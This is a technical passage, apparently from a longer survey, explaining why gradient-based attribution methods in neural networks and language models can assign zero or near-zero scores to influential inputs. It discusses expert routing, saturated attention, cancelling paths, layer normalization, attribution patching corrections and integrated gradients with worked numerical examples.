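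Taking the smaller of two numbers is a milder case, because the result has no jumps. At a = 3 and b = 2, min(a, b) is 2, and its gradient is 0 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b. Lowering a to 0 also lowers the output to 0, but the slope with respect to a becomes 1 as soon as a falls below 2, so checking the gradient along the whole path from a = 3 to a = 0 would reveal a's influence.

Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring items and drops the rest. Suppose k = 1 and two items have scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and values of 10 and −10. The output is the winner's value, 10. The gradient with respect to that value is 1, but the gradient with respect to either score is zero. Adding 0.2 to the second score changes the output from 10 to −10.

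Mixture-of-experts language models contain such a step. In some of their layers, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Only the k best-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs using weights that depend on the same scores. The gradient passes through the weights but not through the selection, so a token in the prompt can have a non-zero gradient that leaves out much of its influence.

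*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured what gradients miss when a model selects experts. It used integrated gradients, whose contributions should add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and a reference input. If one expert replaces another along the path between the two inputs, the output jumps, and the gradients don't capture the jump, so the sum is wrong. Nguyen tested OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 60 questions, with all-zero embeddings as the reference. The median gap between the sum and the true difference was 56% of that difference with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. If coarse steps were the only problem, adding steps should shrink the gap steadily.

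Nguyen then made the model use, at every step, the experts it had selected for the real input. The median gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200, and with 50 steps it was smaller on all 60 questions. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in pilot runs. Expert selection therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the error. However, freezing the experts removes the text's influence on which experts run, so a zero from the frozen version would not rule out influence through the router. Nguyen also found that the scores without freezing still ranked tokens better than chance in most cases, so a method can miss part of the influence and still be useful for finding important tokens.

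Text generation also involves a hard choice, because the model picks one token and appends it to the input for the next. Gradient calculations usually treat the tokens already generated as fixed, so if a word in the prompt caused the model to begin its answer with "No" rather than "Yes", the gradient at a later token omits that influence. In Nguyen's test on 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. Nguyen warns against concluding from such figures that the prompt mattered little, since the prompt also shaped the generated tokens.

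### Products and turning points

The product f(x, y) = xy has a gradient of y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so both gradients are zero at the origin. Moving x any distance by itself has no effect, because y is still 0, but moving both inputs to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. As with the two redundant inputs, the mistake is to conclude that an input also has no influence when the other input has a different value. In that example either input was enough to keep the output at 1, whereas here both inputs must change to move the output from 0.

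The gradient of f(x) = x² is zero at x = 0 because the function has its minimum there, but it is nonzero everywhere else. A step of h in either direction from x = 0 changes the output by h², the most that the curvature bound allows. A step of 0.1 changes it by 0.01, and a step of 3 changes it by 9.

A bad choice of output can put the model at a turning point for every input. In activation patching, a common method for studying the inside of language models, researchers replace one internal activation with its value from a run on another prompt and measure the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying each activation's gradient by the change in that activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, warn that every estimate is zero if the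 output is the distance from the model's original prediction, the measure that Liu and colleagues considered for prompts. Syed and colleagues used other measures, such as the difference between two logits.

The second derivative can correct some of these zeros. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which is half the curvature times the square of the step h. For x² this gives h², which is exact. They also divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a score that flags unreliable estimates. If the first-order estimate is exactly zero, they set the score to infinity, so their procedure always flags it as unreliable.

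The correction helps less where a function is flat. For 1 − exp(−5x), the corrected estimate of how much the output drops when x moves from 1 to 0 is 0.118, but the actual drop is 0.993. Splitting the move into five steps and correcting each one raises the estimate to 0.867. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so a single correction leaves the estimate at zero. Zhang and Wang prove their error bounds for smooth functions, and ReLU is not smooth. The method did well in tests on language models, and the five-step version cut the error by up to 82% on a model with 8 billion parameters.

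They also found that you can't tell whether a component's gradient is reliable by looking at the component alone, because the curvature that matters comes from the rest of the network. That curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. A unit in the steep part of its range can still have a misleading gradient because a later part of the network is flat.

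### Paths that cancel

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x − ReLU(x − 1) for every x. A network built in the second form has two paths from input to output. At x = 2 the ReLU is on, and the direct path's slope of 1 and the ReLU path's slope of −1 add up to a gradient of zero. No unit is off, but the gradient is the same as in the first form because it depends only on the function. The inference from a zero gradient to no influence also fails in the same place, because below x = 1 the ReLU switches off and no longer cancels the direct path.

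If two paths cancel for every input, as in x − x, it is correct to infer from the zero gradient that the input has no effect on the output. The components on those paths still respond to the input, so removing one of them may make the output depend on it.

Near-cancellation is a more common worry because it magnifies small errors. Suppose replacing a component changes the output by 1.00 directly and by −0.90 through later layers, so the true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates only the size of the second change, by 10%, it gives −0.99 for that change and 0.01 for the total, a tenth of the true effect.

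In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found signs of cancellation in language models. They compared the direct and total effects of components that attribution patching had wrongly scored near zero. For two of the worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, so the later layers must have offset most of it. Among components with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. A third bad case had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

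Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the absolute values. In the example above, blocking the layer that carries the −0.99 leaves an estimate of 1.00, which no longer looks negligible. GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer. It can also give a high score to a component that has no effect on the output because its paths cancel exactly. Kramár and colleagues can accept these false positives because they use the scores only to decide which components to test first with real activation patching. They also take absolute values before averaging over prompts, since an effect of 2 on one prompt and −2 on another would otherwise average to zero.

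Terms can cancel within a single token too. The linear estimate for replacing a token multiplies the gradient with respect to each number in its embedding by the change in that number, then adds the products. Products of 3 and −3 give an estimate of zero. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method for classifying examples with missing images, text or table entries, adds the absolute values instead, which gives 6. This score is zero only if every product is zero. Even then, the true effect can be as large as the curvature term, and Shi, Yu and colleagues note that their bound may not hold for a ReLU network if the replacement switches any ReLU on or off.

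### Probability or logit

The same input can have a tiny gradient for one output of a model and a large gradient for another. If a class or token has probability p, the slope with respect to its logit is p(1 − p) for the probability, 1 − p for the log probability, and 1 for the logit itself.

| Probability p | Slope of p | Slope of log p | Slope of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
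| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The input gradient of p or log p contains these shrinking factors, so it tends to shrink as the model becomes confident, regardless of which inputs made it confident. Shi and colleagues use the logit of the predicted class for this reason. The logit's gradient doesn't have to shrink, but it can if earlier parts of the network are flat, as they were in Inception, where the logits saturated along with the probabilities.

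The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoid the fading and, unlike a single logit, do not change when all the logits rise equally. Their slope with respect to the class's own logit is 1 at any level of confidence, and their slopes with respect to the other logits add up to −1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends them for a related task, tracing a model's prediction to its training documents using gradients with respect to the weights. The same caution applies to its analysis, since the slope at the logits stays away from zero but the gradient further back may still be close to zero.

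Whether two inputs are redundant can also depend on which output is explained. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the probability σ(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 100. Removing either one leaves the probability at 1 to more than 40 decimal places, but the logit drops from 200 to 100. They recommend explaining the logit, so that strong evidence does not lose credit because other evidence supports the same class. The probability is still the better choice for checking whether the classification would change without x₁, which it would not.

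For language models, the choice also affects which tokens appear to matter most. Nguyen computed integrated gradients for the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated token, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the logit agreed with the log-probability at 0.57 and with the probability at 0.62. The probability and the log-probability agreed at only 0.47, even though one is the logarithm of the other. Plain gradients at a single input would rank the tokens identically for those two, because the slope of the probability p is p times the slope of log p for every token. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a line of inputs, and p changes along that line, so the two averages weight parts of the line differently.

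## Attention and normalization in language models

Attention and normalization in language models both make the effect of one input depend on the others. Attention weights must sum to one, so increasing one leaves less for the others. Normalization divides a whole vector by a measure of its size, so changing one contribution rescales the rest. Either operation can bring the gradient for a component close to zero even though the output depends heavily on that component.

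The input gradient sums a token's influence through the attention weights and through its value, the vector it supplies. When the softmax is flat, meaning that small changes to its inputs barely change the weights, the token's saliency usually shrinks but does not reach zero, because the value still contributes. The problem is worse for researchers who score components inside the model, because some components act only through the weights. A flat softmax can reduce the scores of these components to zero even when they influence the output.

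### The gradient of an attention score

Each position computes a query vector and compares it with the key vector from every position available to it. The dot product of the query and a key is an attention score, and softmax turns the scores a₁, …, aₙ into the attention weights s₁, …, sₙ. Let z be an output of the model, such as a logit, and let gⱼ = ∂z/∂sⱼ. This is the rate at which z changes with the weight on position j when the other weights are held fixed, so it measures what position j contributes per unit of weight.

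The other weights cannot stay put, however. Raising aⱼ raises sⱼ at a rate of sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at a rate of sⱼsₖ. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, combine these rates with the chain rule:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − [sum over k ≠ j of sⱼsₖgₖ]

Because the weights sum to one, 1 − sⱼ equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting that gives

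∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × [sum over k ≠ j of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)]

The gradient is position j's weight times the weighted sum of the differences between its contribution and the others'. It is close to zero if position j has almost no weight or almost all of it, or if the positions that share the weight all contribute about the same amount.

If every position has the same value vector, the gradient with respect to every attention score is exactly zero. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) proves this in a study of why training breaks down in 1,000-layer diffusion transformers, where this effect strongly suppresses the learning of queries and keys. Here it is correct to infer from the zero gradient that the scores have no influence, because a weighted average of identical vectors is the same whatever the weights are.

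### Attention self-repair

The gradients can all be zero even when only some of the values are equal. In an example from Edin and colleagues, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The gradient for the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. The second score has the same gradient, and the third has a gradient of zero because its weight is zero. Suppressing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing the first two scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

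They call this effect "attention self-repair". It is the same kind of redundancy as in the two-input network of the last section, but here softmax creates it.

A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Scores of 10, 10 and 0 come close to the example. The third weight is about 0.00002, and the gradient with respect to each of the first two scores is about 0.00001. Lowering one of these two scores to −10 changes the output by about 0.00002, while lowering both to −10 reduces the output from almost 1 to about 0.0001.

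This can also matter when only one thing is changed, because a single query helps determine every score. Suppose the keys are 10, 10 and 0 and the query is 1, which gives the same three scores. The gradient with respect to the query is about 0.0002, so the linear estimate for changing the query to −1 is a drop of 0.0005. The actual drop is almost 1, because both high scores fall to −10. Any earlier component that sets this query also has a tiny gradient through the query, although patching that component alone could reverse the result.

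To test whether self-repair occurs in real models, Edin and colleagues looked at the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the contributions gⱼ of all such positions were nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. The counts depend on the chosen thresholds, and a case does not imply that any token has a zero input gradient, since the values still carry information.

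### Saturated attention

When one position has almost all the weight, the softmax is saturated. According to *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026), attention scores can grow during training as the matrices that compute queries and keys grow, and large scores push the softmax towards saturation. The paper offers this as a plausible mechanism for unstable training. Saturation would also leave the trained model with regions where the gradient through the softmax is close to zero.

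Suppose an attention head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0 and scores 10 and 0. Its output equals the weight on the first position, which is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, about 0.99995. The slope of this weight with respect to the first score is about 0.00005. If a researcher patches in a key from another prompt that lowers the first score to −10, attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change of −20 and predicts that the output will drop by about 0.0009, but it actually drops by about 0.9999.

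In 2024, Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives when they applied attribution patching to the language model Pythia-12B. They compared each component's rank by true effect with its rank by estimated effect. Many keys and queries with large true effects ranked low by estimated effect, and patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation were the cause.

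Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched key or query and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimate = sum over positions k of (new sₖ − old sₖ) × gₖ

In the example above, this correction gives −0.9999, which is exact because nothing non-linear follows the softmax. It is also exact for the query that controlled two high scores at once. Correcting all the keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes of the model. On the prompts plotted in the paper, this correction accounted for most of the improvement, and GradDrop, the paper's remedy for cancelling paths, added less.

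The correction applies only to the estimates for keys and queries. A neuron several layers earlier may matter because it changes a query, but the estimate for that neuron still relies on the ordinary gradient through the softmax.

### Layer normalization

The state at each position in a transformer is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Before the next component uses this state, layer normalization subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore doesn't change the normalized state, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

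Division causes more trouble than subtraction because it can partly offset the removal of a component. Suppose normalization only divides a vector by its length, and the output is the first coordinate of the result. If three components add (6, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 5), the total is (12, 5), with a length of 13, and the output is 12/13, or 0.92. Removing one of the first two components leaves (6, 5), with a length of 7.8 and an output of 0.77. The output falls by only 0.15, even though that component supplied half of the first coordinate before normalization, because dividing by a smaller length enlarges what remains. Removing both lowers the output by 0.92, to zero.

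The gradient includes this compensation. The slope with respect to the first coordinate is 0.011, so the gradient estimates the effect of removing one component as 6 × 0.011 = 0.07, less than half the true effect. If the third component had written nothing, the slope would be exactly zero, and removing either of the other two would leave the output at 1.

Edin and colleagues use a remedy called layernorm freeze, which treats the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, this gives each of the first two components an estimated effect of 6/13, or 0.46. That is three times the effect of removing one of them, but the two estimates add up to 0.92, exactly the effect of removing both. Whether freezing improves the estimate depends on whether the researcher wants to know the effect of removing one component or both.

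### Attention weights held fixed

Some attribution methods also treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This makes attention a linear function of the values, so credit is easier to divide. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compare several sets of backward rules in *Matryoshka Attribution* and note that one of them, relevance patching (RelP), detaches the attention weights from the gradient calculation. RelP keeps the total credit constant as it passes back from layer to layer, and they point out that this no longer holds if gradients are allowed to flow through the weights again.

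Holding the attention weights fixed produces a zero gradient that comes from the method. If two positions have values of 1 and 0 and weights of 0.5 each, the true gradient with respect to the first score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.25. With the weights fixed, the gradient is zero for this and every other prompt. Sampling more prompts cannot reveal the error, because all these zeros are correct for a different network, one in which the attention pattern never changes.

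Suppose a prompt names two cities and asks for the country of the second one. The word "second" may matter mainly because it shifts attention from one city to the other. A method that treats attention weights as fixed omits that influence, so it could give "second" a score near zero and most of the credit to the city. A reader might then conclude that the model had ignored the question. Edin and colleagues warn that fixing the weights can discard crucial information in this way, and their method lets the gradient pass through the weights.

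Fixing the attention weights can also help measure how much of an effect passes through them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define the part of an effect that acts through attention as the part that disappears when they freeze every later attention pattern. They studied distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in a model's internal state and patches only that direction. At most places inside the network, a patch trained with an objective that rewarded larger effects changed the output more than patching the whole state did. The excess came mostly through attention, so a calculation with frozen patterns would have missed most of it. But these patches were trained to have a large effect, so the result does not show how much ordinary words act by redirecting attention.

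### The second-order correction

The second-order correction that Zhang and Wang add to attribution patching is more general, because it estimates the error whatever operation causes it. For an activation with many coordinates, let δ be the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to it. By Taylor's theorem,

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

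The correction is the term ½ δᵀHδ. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how quickly H changes between the old activation and the new one. H is too large to compute in full, but software can compute the product Hδ by differentiating the gradient in the direction of δ. In the reported timings, attribution patching took just under three times as long with this Hessian-vector product as without it.

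H describes how the whole network after the patched component responds, which the component's own curvature hardly predicts. When Zhang and Wang tried to correct the estimates for neurons using only the curvature of their activation functions, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction. They conclude that fixes aimed at single operations, including the one for keys and queries, are incomplete. The example with keys shows that such a fix still works well when the softmax right after the patched component causes most of the error.

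They tested the correction on attention heads, which each carry out one attention calculation in a layer. For the five heads with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. If a method's estimate for an important head is near zero, nearly all of that head's true effect therefore counts as error. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the facts task, it completes sentences with facts. The last column of the table shows GIM, Edin and colleagues' method.

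| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |

The correction helped a lot on the names task in two of the three models, but much less on facts. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. Splitting each patch into five steps fixed that.

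One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

### Zero estimates and the reliability score

Since correcting every component takes time, Zhang and Wang correct only the estimates that their reliability score flags:

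R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

Zhang and Wang always flag an estimate of exactly zero, where R is undefined. Software that replaced the undefined value with 0 would mark the estimate as perfectly reliable, and software that skipped it would leave the estimate unchecked. Some flagged zeros will be correct, such as those a mask guarantees, but a researcher can check any of them with one run of activation patching. Zhang and Wang also recommend looking at the bound on the absolute error when an estimate is near zero.

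The second-order correction cannot replace that run. For the saturated key, the first-order estimate is −0.0009 and the second-order term is −0.0091, so R is 10 and the flag works. But the corrected estimate is only −0.01, while five steps give −0.86 and the true effect is −0.9999.

Direct measurements can also improve estimates for unmeasured components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) ran activation patching on a sample of neurons that included those with the smallest estimates. They added the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron and used their remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

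The choice of sample mattered, because the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings when the median error came only from the neurons with the largest estimates. Accurate estimates at the top of a ranking are therefore poor evidence that the estimates near zero are accurate. Even with the better sample, every unmeasured neuron gets the same shift, so the shift cannot pick out one important neuron among thousands with estimates near zero. To check for missed effects, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the low-ranked components and using the results to bound the size of any effect that the ranking missed.

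Using errors from earlier prompts to correct later estimates can also make those estimates worse. Zhang and colleagues learned a typical error for each attention head from some prompts and used it to correct estimates of the head's average effect on other prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completions but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task.

### Individual and joint effects

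Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together. GIM freezes the normalization divisor and halves gradients at products whose two factors depend on the same input. For example, changing x from 3 to 0 lowers the product 4x × 5x by 180, but without the halving, the linear estimate is a drop of 360.

To handle self-repair, GIM divides the attention scores by 2 and recalculates the attention weights during the backward pass. This flattens the weights, so positions with other values contribute more to the gradient. With scores of 10, 10 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for each of the first two scores rises from about 0.00001 to 0.0008. This is still tiny, given that the two scores together control the whole output. But in the cases Edin and colleagues plotted from Llama 3.2 1B, the modified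 gradient matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a method finds the connections that produce a behaviour. It keeps the highest-scoring connections, replaces the others with their values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching, 1.56 for the best version with integrated gradients, and 0.27 for a random ranking. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM scored about the same as integrated gradients.

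Edin and colleagues also compared GIM with five other gradient-based methods for scoring input tokens, using seven models and six datasets, and GIM had the best results in most combinations. One measure was how much the prediction worsens when the top-scoring tokens are removed. On yes-or-no questions with Llama 3.2 1B, GIM scored 0.69, AttnLRP scored 0.66, and the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.18. AttnLRP beat GIM on several other combinations.

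Little of the gain in that example came from the correction for self-repair. Removing it lowered the score only from 0.69 to 0.68, while removing the halving lowered it to 0.45 and removing the frozen divisor lowered it to 0.36. The self-repair correction had a larger effect in some other cases, but the other two changes contributed more on most of the datasets. The success of GIM is therefore only weak evidence that self-repair is the main reason gradients underestimate the influence of tokens.

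Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They judged both methods against the effect of patching one head at a time, which GIM is not designed to estimate. In the self-repair example, suppressing the first score alone has practically no effect, so a method that gives that score a high attribution is wrong by their standard, although it is right by the standard Edin and colleagues use. The result also depends partly on which heads are counted. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M that was not restricted to the top five heads, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

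Edin and colleagues say that the choice between individual and joint effects depends on the causal question, and they acknowledge that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change together. An auditor who wants to know whether a single prompt edit would change the answer needs the effect of that edit, including any compensation by the rest of the network. Someone who wants to rule out a component's influence in every context also needs the joint effects.

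### Learned masks and second derivatives for tokens

Arora and colleagues look for joint effects by training a score for every component, a method called Matryoshka attribution. Each training step randomly chooses how many components to keep, blends the activations of the lower-scoring ones with those from another prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because many components are partly replaced at once, the gradients come from many altered versions of the network, and a component that is redundant in the intact model can have a nonzero gradient in some of them.

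It led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses a hidden test set, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2.13 for GIM. Arora and colleagues also criticise the benchmark's main measure. A pruned network can prefer the right answer more strongly than the full network, so a very high score at one circuit size can hide poor results at another. Large circuits also dominate the average. They propose a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and counts how often the pruned model still prefers the right answer. On that measure, their method does not always beat integrated gradients.

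They found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with theirs mainly about the feed-forward blocks between attention layers, and much less about attention heads. This counts against attention being the main source of error but does not rule it out, because a feed-forward block may matter by changing a later query, and a flat softmax would then lower the estimate of the block's influence.

For input tokens, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine second derivatives with two other measures. They give each token the score

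flow × (β × curvature + γ × masking effect)

Flow measures how much attention-weighted information travels from the token to the predicted position. Curvature comes from second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding, and the masking effect is how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. β and γ set the balance between curvature and the masking effect.

One of their examples, log(1 + eᶻ) for very negative z, shows why the curvature term is not enough. The slope there is nearly zero, but a finite step can still change the output. At z = −10 the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005, so the curvature term also fails to reveal the effect. The masking term does not depend on derivatives and could detect it. However, the formula multiplies the masking term by the flow, so a token with little flow gets a low score even if masking it changes the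 prediction.

HETA scored higher than nine other methods on passages that combine an irrelevant story with the text that answers a question. On a Llama model, it scored 5.10, compared with 3.78 for the next-best method and −0.28 for integrated gradients. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story. As Pramanik and colleagues define it, this cannot exceed 1, so the published figures must use some other scale. Two language models chose the relevant words, so a method scores well by placing attribution where a reader would expect the evidence to be. If the model being explained relied on a word in the story, a method that correctly identified that word would score lower for doing so.

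## Integrated gradients and ablation, and the zeros they produce

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ablation can detect an input's influence even where its gradient is zero, because they also use the model's behaviour at other inputs. But they also produce false zeros, and which ones depends on the other inputs the researcher chooses.

### Averaging the slope along a path

In symbols, the integrated gradients score of input i is its change from the reference input r, which most papers call the baseline, times its average slope on the straight line from r to x:

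IGᵢ(x, r) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

The network f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) has zero gradient with respect to both inputs at (1, 1), because the ReLU is off there. On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), a and b both equal α at a fraction α of the way along, so the ReLU's input is 1 − 2α. The ReLU is therefore on for the first half of the path, where the slope with respect to a is 1, and off for the second half, where the slope is 0. The average slope is 1/2 and a changes by 1, so a's score is 1/2, and the same calculation gives 1/2 for b.

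The scores add up to 1, the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this property completeness in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It holds for any function without jumps along the path, because each small step changes the output by the sum of each input's slope times its change, and these output changes add up to f(x) − f(r).

In practice, software averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total with the true difference and adding points if the two disagree. Individual scores can still be inaccurate when the two agree, because their errors can cancel.

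"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies integrated gradients by axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. One of them, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any input that the function does not depend on. The inference from a zero score to no influence is the converse, which another axiom supports only in a special case: if x and the baseline r differ in a single input and the outputs differ, that input must get a non-zero score.

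When several inputs change together, an influential input can score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. They mention another method that gives each input 1/2, and call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". That is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit, but the zero is wrong as evidence that x₂ has no influence, because changing x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

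### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares an input with a reference input and computes scores in a single backward pass. At each ReLU, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the two-input network, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2 and a and b again get 1/2 each. For min(x₁, x₂), this rule gives the larger input zero, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, which gives each input 1/2 in the example above.

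Unlike gradients, DeepLIFT scores can depend on how a network computes a function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks, which have the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients gives them 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

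### Baselines that hide an input

The formula for integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by xᵢ − rᵢ, so an input that equals its baseline value always scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is also 0, the patient's blood sugar receives no attribution for the model's prediction of high risk. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels score zero even when they make up the object the network recognised.

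The same error can occur with the loan model. The 70-year-old who earns 40 and asks for 30 scores 1, and a 70-year-old with the same income who asks for 20 scores 7. With the second applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole difference of −6 to the amount and assigns zero to age. Yet the refused applicant would have scored 6 at 60, and the lender would have approved the loan.

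Other baselines also have problems. The article on baselines considers the image furthest from the original, which avoids matching pixels but contains a lot of information about the original, so it does not represent missing information. A blurred baseline tends to give higher scores to fine detail, because blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise can match the original in a few pixels by chance. Averaging the scores over many random baselines reduces that problem, but the researcher must then choose a distribution of baselines.

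Averaging over baselines can also create a zero. Suppose the output is 0.2 × income, the applicant earns 40, and the two baselines have incomes of 20 and 60. The scores for income are 4 and −4, so the average is zero. SHAP, a popular attribution method that replaces inputs with values from a distribution, can produce a zero in the same way. Günther, Szabados and colleagues note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) that when the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's SHAP score is its contribution minus its average contribution. An applicant whose income contributes an average amount therefore gets a score of zero for income, however much the model relies on it.

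Integrated gradients can give an input a score of zero even when the input differs from the baseline and the function changes between them. The function 4x(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 again at x = 1. Its slope, 4 − 8x, averages zero between 0 and 1, so with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x a score of zero at x = 1. Every complete method must do the same, because x is the only input and the outputs at the two ends are equal. Replacing 1 with 0 does leave the output unchanged, but replacing it with 0.5 raises the output by 1. The plain gradient at x = 1 is −4, so it detects an influence that integrated gradients misses.

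### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, partly to include the stretch where the output is still changing. The average also includes the stretch where the output has levelled off, and Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much that stretch contributes to the scores in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split the path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total change and computed the scores from each part separately for 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

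| Network | Share of the path before the split | Total size of scores after the split, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.8 |

The total size is the sum of the pixels' absolute scores. By completeness, the signed scores from the flat part add up to only 10% of the change in the logit, so large positive and negative scores from different pixels must cancel in the sum. Each pixel still keeps its own score from the flat part, which affects the map. For example, a pixel that scores 2 while the logit rises and −2 on the flat part ends up with a total score of zero.

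In the reflex camera example from 2016, gradients were nearly zero at high brightness, but Miglani and colleagues found that gradients stayed well above zero on the flat stretch. This difference may be partly because the camera plot used a probability, whose gradient shrinks as it approaches 1, while Miglani and colleagues used logits.

Scores from the steep part of the path alone predicted the effect of removing pixels better than the full scores did. On a measure that compares removing the highest-scoring pixels with removing the lowest-scoring ones, the steep part achieved 0.28 for Inception-v3, the full path 0.25 and the flat part 0.16. The removed pixels were set to zero. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, replacing pixels with random noise instead of zeros changes which methods do best on such a test.

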